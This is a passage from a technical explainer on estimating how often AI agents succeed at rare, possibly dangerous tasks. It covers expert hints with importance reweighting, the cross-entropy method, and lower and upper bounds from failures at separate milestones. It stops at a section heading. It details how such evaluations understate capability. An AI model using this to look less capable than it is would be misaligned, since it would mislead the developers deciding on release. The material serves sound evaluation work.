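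In this example the check is badly misleading. It gives a perfect score to the batch with no runs by hand, which has the worst underestimate, and the lowest score in the table to the batch with one run by hand, whose estimate is almost exactly right. According to Yang and colleagues, the ratio of effective sample size to the number of successes tends to 1/(1 + χ²) in the long run. Here that is 1/81, so 100 helped successes have an effective sample size of about 1.2, but this can be seen from a batch only if it contains a run by hand.

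The problem is hard to avoid because the assisted policy too rarely produces the runs with the largest weights, so those runs are the most likely to be missing from the data. Estimating χ² from the same batch fails for the same reason. Yang and colleagues give a toy example in which most batches miss the neglected successes, making the estimate of χ² far too low. They use effective sample size to adjust the training of their proposals, but warn that it can stay high even when χ² is arbitrarily large.

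The standard error calculated from the data has a similar weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a number of samples, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. Since some problems need far more samples than others, a small estimated variance can't reliably show that the estimate has converged. Their bound on the number is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But they also give an ordinary example, where each sample is a series of 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the real error is not small.

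Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead measuring the heaviest sample's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated batches. The evaluator accepts the estimate if this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The check would correctly reject the estimate in the tool example, where the average for batches of 100 is about 0.45. But they also describe a case where it fails, in which the proposal draws a whole number from 1 to a large N with equal probability, while the target gives slightly more than half of its probability to N. Until the proposal draws N, every weight is one half, so the check gives an excellent result even though the estimate is half of what it should be.

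For an agent, the equivalent is a route to success that the hint makes so unlikely that it never appears, even in repeated batches. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one shows only that the observed successes have similar weights, not that none are missing.

### Why long runs are harder

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show how many samples the method needs. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which here is the average of ln(q*/q) over the agent's own successes:

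KL(q*‖q) = average over runs from q* of ln[q*(run) / q(run)]

The required number of runs is roughly exp(KL), with KL measured in nats. How far above this number is enough, and how far below is too few, depends on how much the logarithm of q*/q varies from one success to another. If this variation is small, the theorem implies that an estimate from too few runs will probably be too low.

In the tool example, KL is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats, and exp(3.8) is about 46. This is far below the 8,000 runs from the variance formula, partly because 8,000 runs give 10% error, whereas around exp(KL) runs the estimate only starts to have a reasonable chance of being roughly right. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that χ² is also sensitive to rare, very large weights, while KL dampens them by averaging the weights' logarithms. As a result, exp(KL) can never exceed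 χ² + 1, which is 81 here, but it can be smaller by any factor. In the coin example, the formulas of Chatterjee and Diaconis give about 3,700 samples from KL and 2.8 million from the variance.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived minimum sample sizes from both measures. Beh and colleagues have since replaced the approximate rule with an exact condition. The relative error goes to zero in the limit if and only if w/μ, for a run drawn from the agent's unaided successes, becomes negligible compared with the number of runs. In the tool example, the unaided agent typically succeeds by hand, and w/μ for such a success is 90, so 100 runs are too few and 8,000 are ample.

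The exponential in the rule matters when runs are long. When the agent has no help, q*/p = 1/μ for every success, so the divergence is ln(1/μ). For an event with a probability of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats, and exp(13.8) is about a million, the average number of runs needed for one success. To match the ideal proposal, help has to change the unaided policy by 13.8 nats in total, whether the run has fifty tokens or fifty thousand. Most of that change is at the few points where the agent's next action strongly affects its chance of success.

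In the three-decision example, the total is ln(2,000), or 7.6 nats. The hint supplies 6.0 nats, and the remaining 1.6 correspond to about five runs, the average number needed for one success at r = 0.2.

A hint rarely changes only the decisions that matter. It stays in the context while the agent writes everything else, so it also slightly shifts the probabilities of those tokens, and the shifts add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the hint adds an unneeded 0.01 nats per token. Over 5,000 tokens that makes 50 nats, so reweighting would need about exp(50), or 5 × 10^21, runs. Even if the hinted agent succeeded every time, running the agent without the hint a few million times would give a far better estimate.

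A shift of 0.01 nats is very small. If the unaided agent starts a sentence with "Let me" half the time and "I'll" otherwise, and the hinted agent chooses "Let me" 57% of the time, the divergence at that point is about 0.01 nats. For a one-in-a-million event and a run of 5,000 tokens, hints stop being worthwhile when the divergence averages 0.0028 nats per token, even if they are otherwise perfect.

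Changes in wording and style therefore affect the weight as much as changes of plan do. A hinted agent may sound more confident, skip the comments in its code, or spend less time reasoning about alternatives, and all of this enters the weight even though it doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. The hint can also remove false starts. An agent working alone may try three wrong files before it opens the right one, and most of its successes may look like this. With the hint, it goes straight to the right file and succeeds in a way it almost never would alone.

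Only the agent's own tokens count toward the total. Long hints and tool outputs add no ratios of their own, but a reasoning model that thinks for thousands of tokens before each command adds thousands of ratios per command.

A high assisted success rate does not rule out any of this. Beh and colleagues prove that r is at least exp(−KL), so a proposal close to q* must succeed fairly often, but a proposal that succeeds often can still be far from q*. The expert in the tool example achieves r = 1 with a divergence of 3.8 nats, and an expert who sent only one run in a billion by hand would achieve the same r with a divergence of about 18 nats.

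### Making helped runs more like unaided ones

One remedy is to give less help. A short, plainly worded hint is less likely to change the agent's style, though what matters is how it affects the agent's tokens, not how long it is. A vaguer hint can also help, unless it is so vague that the agent goes back to failing. Yang and colleagues draw a related distinction between the signals that train their proposals. A signal that also favours some failures mostly wastes samples, but one that neglects some of the successes can produce extremely large weights. The same should hold for hints. A vague hint that leaves the mix of successes unchanged but works only one time in ten needs 900 runs for 10% error, compared with 8,000 for the expert who always gets a success but nearly always with the tool.

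An expert who knows about both routes can do much better by writing a hint for each. If half the runs succeed by hand and half succeed with the tool, χ² falls from 80 to 0.64, and 64 runs are enough for 10% error. The shares only have to give each important route a reasonable number of runs. They don't have to match the agent's own 90% and 10%, which nobody would know in advance.

The expert can also withdraw the help early, so that the mismatch stops growing. Suppose the agent in the three-decision example writes 5,000 tokens, and the hint adds an unneeded 0.01 nats to each. If the hint stays to the end, the divergence is 1.6 + 50 = 51.6 nats. If the expert removes it after 200 tokens, when the agent has opened the right file, the unneeded part shrinks to 2 nats. But the agent must then recognise the flaw by itself, so r falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the total is 3.9 + 2 = 5.9 nats, or about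 370 runs. That is fewer than the 2,000 for the unaided agent, though not by a large factor. Early withdrawal helps most when the difficulty is at the start of the task. If the difficulty is at the end, the expert could give the hint shortly before the agent needs it.

Token-by-token mixing, which Angell and colleagues use to guarantee coverage, also weakens the help throughout. With α = 0.9, 90% of each next-token probability comes from the unaided policy, so each small shift in wording becomes a tenth as large. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so it falls to about a hundredth, and the 50 unneeded nats become about 0.5. But mixing also shrinks the useful part of the help. If each decision in the example depends on a single token, the probability of opening the right file drops from 0.8 to 0.098, and r drops to about 0.005. The total is then about 5.9 nats,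 much the same as with early withdrawal. The best compromise depends on the task, and Angell and colleagues used a form of the cross-entropy method to jointly choose how strongly to alter the model, the mixing share, and when to switch back to the original model.

Token-by-token mixing gives no useful limit on a run's weight. Each token's ratio is at most 1/α, but the run's weight is the product of these ratios, so the limit for T tokens is (1/α)^T. With α = 0.9 and 5,000 tokens, this is about 10^229.

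If an evaluator mixes whole runs and gives no hint in a share α of them, no weight w can exceed 1/α. Since the average of w × S is μ, the average of w² × S is then at most μ/α. The evaluator therefore needs at most about 1/α times as many runs as plain repetition would need for the same error. With one unaided run in ten, even a terrible hint can increase the number of runs needed by at most a factor of about ten.

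But this protection is weak when μ is small. If μ is 0.001, a single success with the maximum weight of ten would still raise the estimate from a batch of 1,000 runs to at least 0.01. In the tool example, giving no hint in a tenth of the runs raises the weight of a success achieved by hand only from 0.09 to 0.099, because nearly all such successes still come from hinted runs.

Whole-run mixing also finds routes the expert doesn't know only as fast as the unaided agent does. Suppose the expert had never thought of working by hand, and the hint ruled it out. Of 1,000 runs, 100 would be unaided, and the chance that any of them succeeded by hand would be about 9%. In the other 91% of experiments, the evaluator would see about 900 successes with the tool, all with nearly the same weight, and would underestimate μ by a factor of about ten.

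## Improving the proposal by the cross-entropy method

An evaluator can't sample from the ideal proposal q*, but can move toward it by using the successes from one batch of assisted runs to adjust the help given in the next. A standard procedure for this is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s to estimate the probabilities of rare events in networks. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces it to a 1997 algorithm that looked for the proposal whose estimates had the lowest variance. That search generally requires complicated numerical optimisation. The cross-entropy method instead minimises the KL divergence between q* and the proposal, which often has a solution with a simple formula.

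### Finding the closest proposal

The evaluator first fixes a family of proposals, such as every way of dividing the runs among three hints, and then looks for the member with the smallest divergence from q*. The divergence is a difference between two averages over the agent's own successes:

KL(q*‖q) = E_{q*}[ln q*(run)] − E_{q*}[ln q(run)]

The first average is the same for every q, so the closest proposal is the one with the largest second average. That proposal gives the agent's own successes the highest average log-probability.

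The evaluator has no sample of those successes, but can reweight runs from a proposal already in use, q_old. Since q* = p × S/μ,

E_{q*}[ln q(run)] = (1/μ) × E_{q_old}[w × S × ln q(run)], with w = p(run)/q_old(run)

The unknown μ multiplies every candidate's result by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice. With a batch of runs from q_old, the evaluator picks the q that maximises

Σ w(run) × S(run) × ln q(run)

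This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that each success counts in proportion to its importance weight. A success the agent could easily have reached alone counts much more than one that depended almost entirely on the hint. Failures don't affect the fit, and neither do the environment's replies, which add the same amount to ln q for every candidate.

### The procedure

1. Choose a starting proposal, the number of rounds and the number of runs per round.
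2. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and record the help that each run received.
3. Compute the importance weight of every success.
4. Refit the proposal by maximising the weighted log-likelihood above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the planned number of rounds.
6. Freeze the proposal, draw fresh runs from it, and estimate μ from those runs alone.

De Boer and colleagues use the method to estimate the probability that the shortest path through a network of five links with random lengths exceeds a threshold. Five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final 100,000 samples gave a probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with an estimated error of 3%. Plain repetition needed 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing time for the same precision.

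That example required fitting only five numbers. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, show that the method can be inaccurate when there are more. They estimate the probability of getting at least 48 heads from 80 coins that each land heads 10% of the time, which is about 8.1 × 10^−28. When they fitted a separate number for each coin on 50,000 draws, they typically got an estimate of 3 × 10^−28. When they fitted the same 80 numbers on 10,000 draws taken approximately from q*, they got 7.96 × 10^−28. The first fit was too noisy because it relied on weighted samples from a series of imperfect proposals.

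An evaluator with a few hundred assisted runs should therefore adjust only a handful of features. Unaided successes from earlier tests of the same agent would be especially useful for the fit, because they are draws from q* and can be weighted equally without correction.

### Choosing among hints

In the two-route example, the agent completes the task with a tool in 0.01% of its unaided runs and by hand in 0.09%. Let the expert write one hint for each route, and assume that a hinted run always follows its hint and succeeds. The evaluator draws the hint for each run at random, with a 99% chance of the tool hint. For a choice among discrete options like this, the refit has a simple formula:

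new share of a hint = total weight of the successes with that hint / total weight of all successes

A typical batch of 100 runs gives the following update.

| Hint | Runs | Weight of each success | Total weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Work by hand | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 90% |

One round takes the proposal from 99:1 to 10:90, which is the agent's own mix of successes and therefore the ideal proposal.

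When several hints can lead to the same run, the evaluator should use average-hint weights in this formula. Each update is then one step toward the best shares, so the evaluator needs to repeat it.

Some hints have several parts, such as a file to start from and a method to use. If successful runs by hand start from one file and successful runs with the tool start from another, fitting the file and the method separately would often pair a file with the wrong method. A mixture of complete hints keeps the right pairs together. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) uses mixtures for the same reason in networks whose components depend on each other, and reports much better estimates than with a model that treats the components as independent.

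### Losing a route

There is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no run by hand. The tool hint then has all the weight, so the update gives the other hint a share of zero. Later batches can't restore that share because none of their runs receive the hint. Every later estimate is 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, and fresh runs at the end do not correct it.

*Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) describes this "zero count problem" for networks such as power grids. If a component never appears in some state in one batch, the fit gives that state a probability of zero, and the final estimate can be far too low. Here, an evaluator could try to avoid the problem by giving the second hint to exactly one run in every hundred, but if that hint worked only one time in ten, most batches would still contain no success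 with it.

De Boer and colleagues suggest a smoothed update, which blends the fitted shares with the previous ones. They recommend it mainly for optimisation problems, where they found that giving the new fit a weight of 40% to 90% worked best. With a weight of 70%, a first batch that misses the second hint lowers its share from 1% to 0.3% instead of zero. The next batch of 100 then has a 26% chance of including it. If that batch misses it too, the share falls to 0.09%, and it keeps falling with each further miss. Counting the first batch, there is about a 24% chance that the hint never appears in any batch, however long the evaluator continues.

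Chan and colleagues' 2022 method sets a floor instead. It acts as if every option had already appeared b times. With N runs and K hints,

smoothed share = (N × fitted share + b) / (N + K × b)

For N = 100, K = 2 and b = 5, a hint with a fitted share of zero still gets a share of 5/110, or 4.5%, so the next batch has a 99% chance of including it. The same adjustment lowers a fitted share of 90% to 86%, which adds only about one run to the number needed for 10% error.

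This floor protects only hints that have already been written. Always leaving a share of the runs unaided also covers routes the expert doesn't know, though it finds them only as fast as the unaided agent does. Once a run succeeds by one of these routes, the evaluator can read it and write a hint for that route.

### Adjusting the detail and the timing

For features other than the choice of hint, the evaluator can rescore the successes from one batch under each candidate setting and compare the weighted averages, without any new runs. Here are three successes from a batch in which half the runs had a brief hint and half a detailed one.

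| Success | Share of total weight | Log-probability with the brief hint | Log-probability with the detailed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −210 | −204 |
| B | 60% | −205 | −214 |
| C | 20% | −212 | −206 |
| Weighted average | | −207.4 | −210.4 |

The brief hint has the higher weighted average because it makes run B, the success most typical of the unaided agent, more probable. The detailed hint makes the other two runs more probable and has the higher plain average (−208 against −209). The gap of 3 nats in the weighted average corresponds to a factor of about 20 in the number of runs. Three successes are far too few to rely on in practice, because the weighted average is itself an importance-sampling estimate and a missing success with a large weight could reverse the choice.

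Adjusting when the hint is withdrawn takes little compute. If the scaffold deletes the hint after token s, the run's log-probability is the sum of its per-token log-probabilities, computed with the hint up to s and without it afterward. Scoring each success once with the hint and once without it therefore gives the log-probability for every possible withdrawal time.

The table gives the gains and costs in nats for the three-decision example if the agent has opened the right file by token 200 and recognised the flaw by token 1,000. The unneeded 0.01 nats per token is the same as before.

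| Hint withdrawn after | Gain from the decisions | Cost of other changes | Net gain over no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 3.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 tokens | 6.0 | 10 | −4.0 |
| 5,000 tokens (the end) | 6.0 | 50 | −44.0 |

The update gives 200 tokens, so the divergence remains the 5.9 nats calculated earlier. Chan and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a lower limit on the error for any divergence. Under this limit, 10% error with N runs requires a divergence of no more than ln(1 + 0.01N), so 5.9 nats requires at least 37,000 runs. The best member of a family can still be a poor proposal, and then the evaluator needs different hints rather than more rounds of fitting.

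### Fixing the unaided share

The method can also fit the share of runs that get no hint, but this would remove the protection those runs provide. In one example, nine tenths of the runs get one of the two hints, in a 99:1 ratio, and the rest get none. About 1% of the successes by hand then come from unaided runs, and almost none of the successes with the tool do. The update therefore cuts the unaided share from 10% to about 0.9%, and further rounds push it toward zero.

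Reducing the share of unaided runs improves the fit, because the hints produce every observed success more often than the unaided agent does. But the proposal includes unaided runs to cover successes that haven't been observed yet, which have no weight in the fit. The evaluator should therefore set the share of unaided runs in advance and keep it fixed.

### Why the final runs must be new

If an evaluator skips step 6 and rescores the old runs as if they had come from the refitted proposal, the weights will be too small, because the refit raised the probability of those runs. In an extreme case, the proposal family is so flexible that the refit gives each of 100 observed successes a probability of 1/100. Each weight is then 100 × p(run), and the average weight is the sum of those 100 runs' unaided probabilities. For long runs, that sum is practically zero, even if the agent often succeeds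 in other ways.

Keeping the original weights avoids this error. A batch weighted by the proposal it came from gives an unbiased estimate if the evaluator commits to using it before seeing the result. If an evaluator instead draws two batches of 100 from the 99:1 proposal and reports the one with the smaller standard error, the reported estimate averages about 0.0005, half the true value, because the batch that looks more precise is usually the one with fewer runs by hand. Choosing a proposal because its estimates looked stable, and then reporting those same estimates, has a similar effect.

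Drawing fresh runs from a frozen proposal prevents both errors, and these runs should make up most of the budget. Kroese and colleagues give an example with 1,000 samples for fitting and 100,000 for the final estimate. Angell and colleagues also chose their settings first, on a subset of questions, before drawing the samples for their estimates. The evaluator has to keep a fresh run even if its weight is enormous, because discarding the batch and refitting would bring back the same selection.

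### Where the first successes come from

If every run in the first batch fails, all the terms in the fitting formula are zero, so every proposal fits equally well. The classical solution is to start with an easier target, which requires a score that measures how close each sample came to the event. The evaluator treats the best 1% to 10% of the samples as successes for that round, refits the proposal to them, and raises the target in the next round. In de Boer and colleagues' network, the successive targets were path lengths of 0.58, 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2, the real threshold. The 2022 method of Chan and colleagues replaces the sharp cut-off with partial credit that becomes stricter each round.

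Agent tasks often lack such a score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data through some combination of tool calls. It is clear whether the agent deleted the data, but there may be no natural measure of how close a harmless run came to doing so. Some tasks have milestones, such as the steps of a simulated attack, but these can skew the fit. If the tool route passes several milestones early and the manual route passes none until the end, the best tenth of the first batch will consist of tool runs. The fitted proposal could then stop sampling the manual route before the evaluator has seen a single success.

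An expert's hint can produce complete successes in the first round without any score. The derivation above allows any starting proposal with coverage, so the first round can use hinted runs. However, these runs follow the expert's ideas about the task, whereas intermediate targets start from the agent's own behaviour. Starting with several different hints in equal shares reduces this problem. In the two-route example, a batch of 100 runs with a 50:50 start will almost certainly include both routes, and the first update gives shares close to 10:90.

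### The difference from training for success

De Boer and colleagues also use the cross-entropy method for optimisation, with almost the same algorithm but without the importance weights. In many applications, they found that it ended up producing the same solution every time. This is fine for finding one good solution but useless for estimating μ.

Suppose the two hints start at 50:50, and the tool hint works every time but the by-hand hint works only half the time. Without weights, the tool hint's share of the successes is 67% after the first round, 80% after the second, 89% after the third and 99.9% after the tenth. With weights, the shares settle at 10:90, because successes by hand are fewer but each has a higher weight, which makes up for the difference.

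The trade-off is that the weighted update produces a lower assisted success rate. At 10:90, only 55% of the runs succeed, compared with nearly all after ten unweighted rounds. Training an agent or a hint writer only to raise the success rate does not reward this trade-off. Yang and colleagues warn that the pressure that makes an event common can also concentrate the proposal on a few easily found ways of reaching it, and their unweighted refits of a language model led to severe underestimates.

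## What reweighted runs can prove about ability and inability

An estimate from fresh runs is right on average, but a developer deciding on a release needs a bound on μ that holds with known confidence. Reweighted runs give lower bounds with very few assumptions. Upper bounds, which a developer needs to argue inability, are much harder to get.

### Lower bounds from Markov's inequality

Every term in the estimate is zero or positive, and the estimate has expected value μ. Such a quantity can't often be far above its average. If it exceeded 20μ more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above μ. This is Markov's inequality. In general, the estimate exceeds μ/δ with probability at most δ, so with confidence 1 − δ,

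μ ≥ δ × estimate

An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore shows with 95% confidence that μ is at least 1 in 200,000. Even at that rate, an attacker who makes a million independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound needs no assumption about the spread of the weights. In the tool example, 37% of batches gave an estimate of 1 in 10,000 when μ was 1 in 1,000, because they included no runs done by hand. The lower bound from such a batch is still valid, though it is 200 times smaller than μ. The factor of 20 guards against the opposite error, in which a rare run with an enormous weight inflates the estimate. In the two-route example with own-hint weights, about one experiment in ten gave an estimate of 0.011 when μ was 0.002. Dividing by 20 gives 0.00055, which is below μ.

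*Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) applies the same idea to belief networks, which are models of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Earlier methods for these networks needed a number of samples inversely proportional to the probability in question. Markov's inequality gives a lower bound even with one sample, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound is near the true value.

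One of their remedies is to draw several independent batches and use the smallest estimate. The smallest of five estimates exceeds μ by a given factor only if all five do, so dividing it by only 1.8, the fifth root of 20, gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. In the example with three decisions, where μ is 0.0005, a single batch of 1,000 runs typically gives a lower bound of 0.000025, while five batches of 200 typically give about 0.00023. But if any of the five batches contains no successes, the bound is zero.

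Using the largest estimate is riskier. If an evaluator tries twenty hints and reports only the highest estimate, they must divide it by about 390 instead of 20, according to another formula that Gogate and colleagues derive.

The lower bound also requires the expected estimate to be no higher than μ. Missing routes lower the expected estimate, so they don't invalidate the bound. Leaving the hint in the context when scoring p raises the expected estimate, by a factor of 400 in the three-decision example, and dividing by 20 doesn't offset that.

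### Tighter lower bounds

Markov's inequality uses only the average of the weights. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe and extend a method that uses the whole sequence. It tests each candidate value m for the success rate with an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with $1, and after each run the money changes by a factor of

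1 + λ × (w × S − m)

The gambler chooses the stake λ before the run, from zero up to just under 1/m, so the money never becomes negative. If m is the true success rate, w × S averages m, so the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator therefore rejects every candidate for which the money reaches $20 and takes the smallest remaining candidate as the lower bound.

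In the three-decision example, every success has a weight of 0.0025. To test the candidate m = 0.0004, the gambler uses a stake of λ = 100, so each success multiplies the money by 1.21 and each failure by 0.96. After 200 successes and 800 failures, the gambler has about $237, so the evaluator rejects 0.0004. Using the same stake for every candidate gives a lower bound of about 0.00042, which is close to the true success rate of 0.0005 and 17 times the bound from Markov's inequality.

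The evaluator doesn't need to know the largest possible weight. The limit also holds at every sample size at once, so the evaluator may watch the results and stop at any time. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that it remains valid when the sampling policy changes in response to earlier data. So with own-hint weights, an expert may still write each new hint after reading the previous runs.

A lower bound can be useful even when the importance weights have infinite variance. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) reports a simulation with such weights in which its lower bound still converged, while a standard bound based on the observed variance was not guaranteed to. In another simulation, the largest weight appeared after about 100 samples and visibly lowered the standard bound, even though a large weight is evidence of a higher average. The paper's bound was unaffected.

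### Why a low estimate proves little

Suppose an agent completes a task in half of its unaided runs, always by a route that it takes only once in a million runs when given a hint. Its successes in 1,000 hinted runs would almost certainly look like those of an agent that doesn't know the route. A formula that uses only the successful runs can't distinguish the two agents, so it can't give a reliable upper bound on the unaided success rate without a further assumption.

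One possible assumption concerns the spread of the weights. A lemma in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) limits how far an average of independent, non-negative quantities can fall below its expected value. For n runs at 95% confidence, it gives

μ ≤ estimate + √(6 × E_q[w² × S] / n)

In the tool example, the true value of E_q[w² × S] is about 0.000081. For a batch of 100 runs with none by hand, this gives an upper limit of about 0.0023, which is correctly above the true success rate. But the evaluator doesn't know the true value of E_q[w² × S]. If they estimate it from the same batch, they get about 0.00000001. The upper limit is then 0.00013, roughly an eighth of the true success rate.

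### Upper bounds from a maximum weight

An upper bound is also possible if no successful run, observed or not, has a weight above some number W. Replacing every weight in the formula for μ by W can only increase the result, so

μ = E_q[w × S] ≤ W × E_q[S] = W × r

The assisted success rate r is easy to bound from data. In the three-decision example, W is 0.0025. If 200 of 1,000 assisted runs succeed, r is at most 22.2% with 95% confidence. Multiplying that limit by W gives μ ≤ 0.00056.

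If all n helped runs fail, r is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is then

μ ≤ 3W/n

Whole-run mixing with an unaided share α guarantees W = 1/α, so n failures give μ ≤ 3/(αn). The failures of the αn unaided runs give the same limit on their own. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, both calculations give 3%, so the 900 hinted runs do not tighten the limit.

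Hinted runs are more informative than unaided ones only if W is below one. With W = 0.01, for example, 1,000 hinted failures would be as informative as 100,000 unaided failures. However, W = 0.01 means that the hint makes every successful run at least 100 times as likely. Samples can't establish this, because the hint suppresses the runs that would violate it. If every hinted run fails, the evaluator has no successful run whose weight they could check.

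Assuming a value for W also assumes much of the conclusion. Since μ ≤ W × r and r can't exceed one, W = 0.01 already implies that the agent succeeds alone in at most 1% of runs.

### Upper bounds from weighted failures

Waudby-Smith and colleagues get an upper bound on μ without knowing W by weighting the failures instead of the successes. The expected value of w × (1 − S) is 1 − μ, so a lower bound on the unaided failure rate gives an upper bound on μ. In the suppressed-route example, the weighted failures would average about one half, and the evaluator could not rule out that the other half of the agent's unaided runs succeed.

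This bound is valid but poorly suited to runs in which the agent is helped to succeed. To show that μ is at most 1 in 10,000, the weighted failures must account for at least 99.99% of the agent's unaided behaviour. At an assisted success rate of 0.2, a fifth of the runs contribute zero, so even if all the failures had equal weights, the standard error after n runs would be about 0.5/√n. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take 25 million runs, whereas 30,000 unaided runs that all failed would prove the same limit directly.

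### When helped failure implies unaided failure

Evaluators can also bound the unaided success rate μ without using weights. If help doesn't lower the overall chance of success, then μ is at most the helped success rate r, so if all n helped runs fail, evaluators can conclude that μ is at most about 3/n. This assumption concerns only the two overall success rates, while W = 1 would require the hint to make no successful run less likely.

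The resulting upper bound is no tighter than the one n unaided failures would give, but it also applies to an attacker who has the same hint. To conclude that the unaided success rate μ is much lower than 3/n, the evaluator needs to know by what factor the help should have raised the success rate.

Even the claim that help does no harm can be false. Suppose an agent working alone completes a task in 1 run out of 100 by patiently trying simple methods. An expert recommends a more elegant method that a specialist could carry out, but this agent completes it only once in 10,000 tries. The agent follows the advice in 95% of its runs and otherwise behaves as before, so its success rate falls to about 0.06%. If an evaluator collected 1,000 helped runs, there would be a 55% chance that all of them failed. The evaluator would then conclude that μ is at most 0.3% when it is 1%.

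A hint can lower an agent's success rate even if it describes the agent's most common route to success. If the hint in the tool example makes the agent always work by hand but doesn't make it better at doing so, the success rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100, because the agent no longer tries the tool. A hint may also lead the agent to use up a limited token budget checking it, or to refuse the task because the hint makes a harmful purpose obvious.

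An evaluator can test the claim that a hint does no harm on easier tasks, where the success rates with and without the hint are both high enough to measure. A type of hint that does harm on easy tasks is unsuitable, but one that helps there could still mislead the agent on the hard task. The evaluator can also collect n failures with each of several hints. The limit of 3/n then holds if at least one of the hints does no harm, even if the evaluator doesn't know which one.

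Sometimes the evaluator can measure the factor by which help raises the success rate. Suppose a hint does nothing except raise the chance of opening the right file from 2% to 80%, and the agent can't succeed without that file. Then r is 40 times μ, and if 1,000 helped runs all fail, the evaluator can conclude that μ is at most about 1 in 13,000. This tighter bound comes from knowing how the task divides into steps.

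### What failures at separate milestones can certify

Milestone tests, which start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, extend this reasoning to a whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what follows when the agent fails every such test.

In their model, a task has k milestones that the agent must pass in order, and it has a budget of B attempts, each at a single milestone. The result depends on how much progress a failure erases. With a full reset, the agent returns to the beginning and needs k successes in a row. That sequence can end at any of B − k + 1 points in the budget, and the probability that it ends at a given point is at most the product of the milestone success probabilities p₁, …, p_k. Adding these up gives

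P(completion within B attempts) ≤ (B − k + 1) × p₁ × … × p_k

If the agent keeps its progress, the successes need not be consecutive, and the first factor becomes the number of ways to choose k of the B attempts. The paper also covers tasks with checkpoints that save progress only at some milestones.

Multiplying the milestone probabilities can give a low upper bound on the success rate from a short record of failures. If an agent fails all forty attempts at a complete task, we can be 97.5% confident that its success rate is at most 8.8%. If it instead fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, the largest product of probabilities consistent with the record at the same confidence level is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000.

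The paper applies this to published results from Google DeepMind's tests of two early models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. DeepMind had reported a Bayesian upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. From the forty failures, they certify 169 attempts with a full reset, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The limit is 166 when counted in complete trials, each ending at the first failure or at completion.

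The table shows the certified number of attempts for other records of this kind, again with four milestones, a 1% risk and 97.5% confidence. The full-reset numbers come from the formula above.

| Failures at each milestone | Attempts, full reset | Attempts, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

They also prove the minimum number of failures an evaluator needs. As the acceptable risk ε becomes small and completion within the budget stays rare, the minimum for confidence 1 − δ approaches ln(1/δ) × (B/ε)^(1/k) with a full reset, and ln(1/δ) × B/(k! × ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress. In both cases the best design divides the tests equally among the milestones. For a million attempts, four milestones and a risk of 1 in 10,000, the minimum is roughly 1,200 failures with a full reset and 16 million if the agent keeps its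 progress.

These results depend on assumptions that the milestone tests don't check. At every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than it was from the prepared state. An agent that learns from its failed attempts could violate this, and so could one that finds it easier to continue from its own files than from a human's. The estimate can also be too low if success at different milestones has a shared cause. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having some piece of knowledge, and this alone decides whether it passes both milestones of a task. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

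The model also assumes that agents cannot skip milestones or reach the goal by another route. An experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that this assumption often fails. They compared milestone estimates with success rates from 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, chosen because each step depended on the one before. When success required passing every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. Agents had reached correct answers without following the prescribed steps, and failures at those steps place no limit on how often that happens.

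## Whether recorded token probabilities are accurate enough

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator knows each token's exact probability with and without the hint. In practice, the software that computes these probabilities rounds its results, and sometimes the probabilities describe a different distribution from the one the tokens were sampled from. An error that is negligible for one token can change the weight of a long run by many orders of magnitude.

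### How small errors add up

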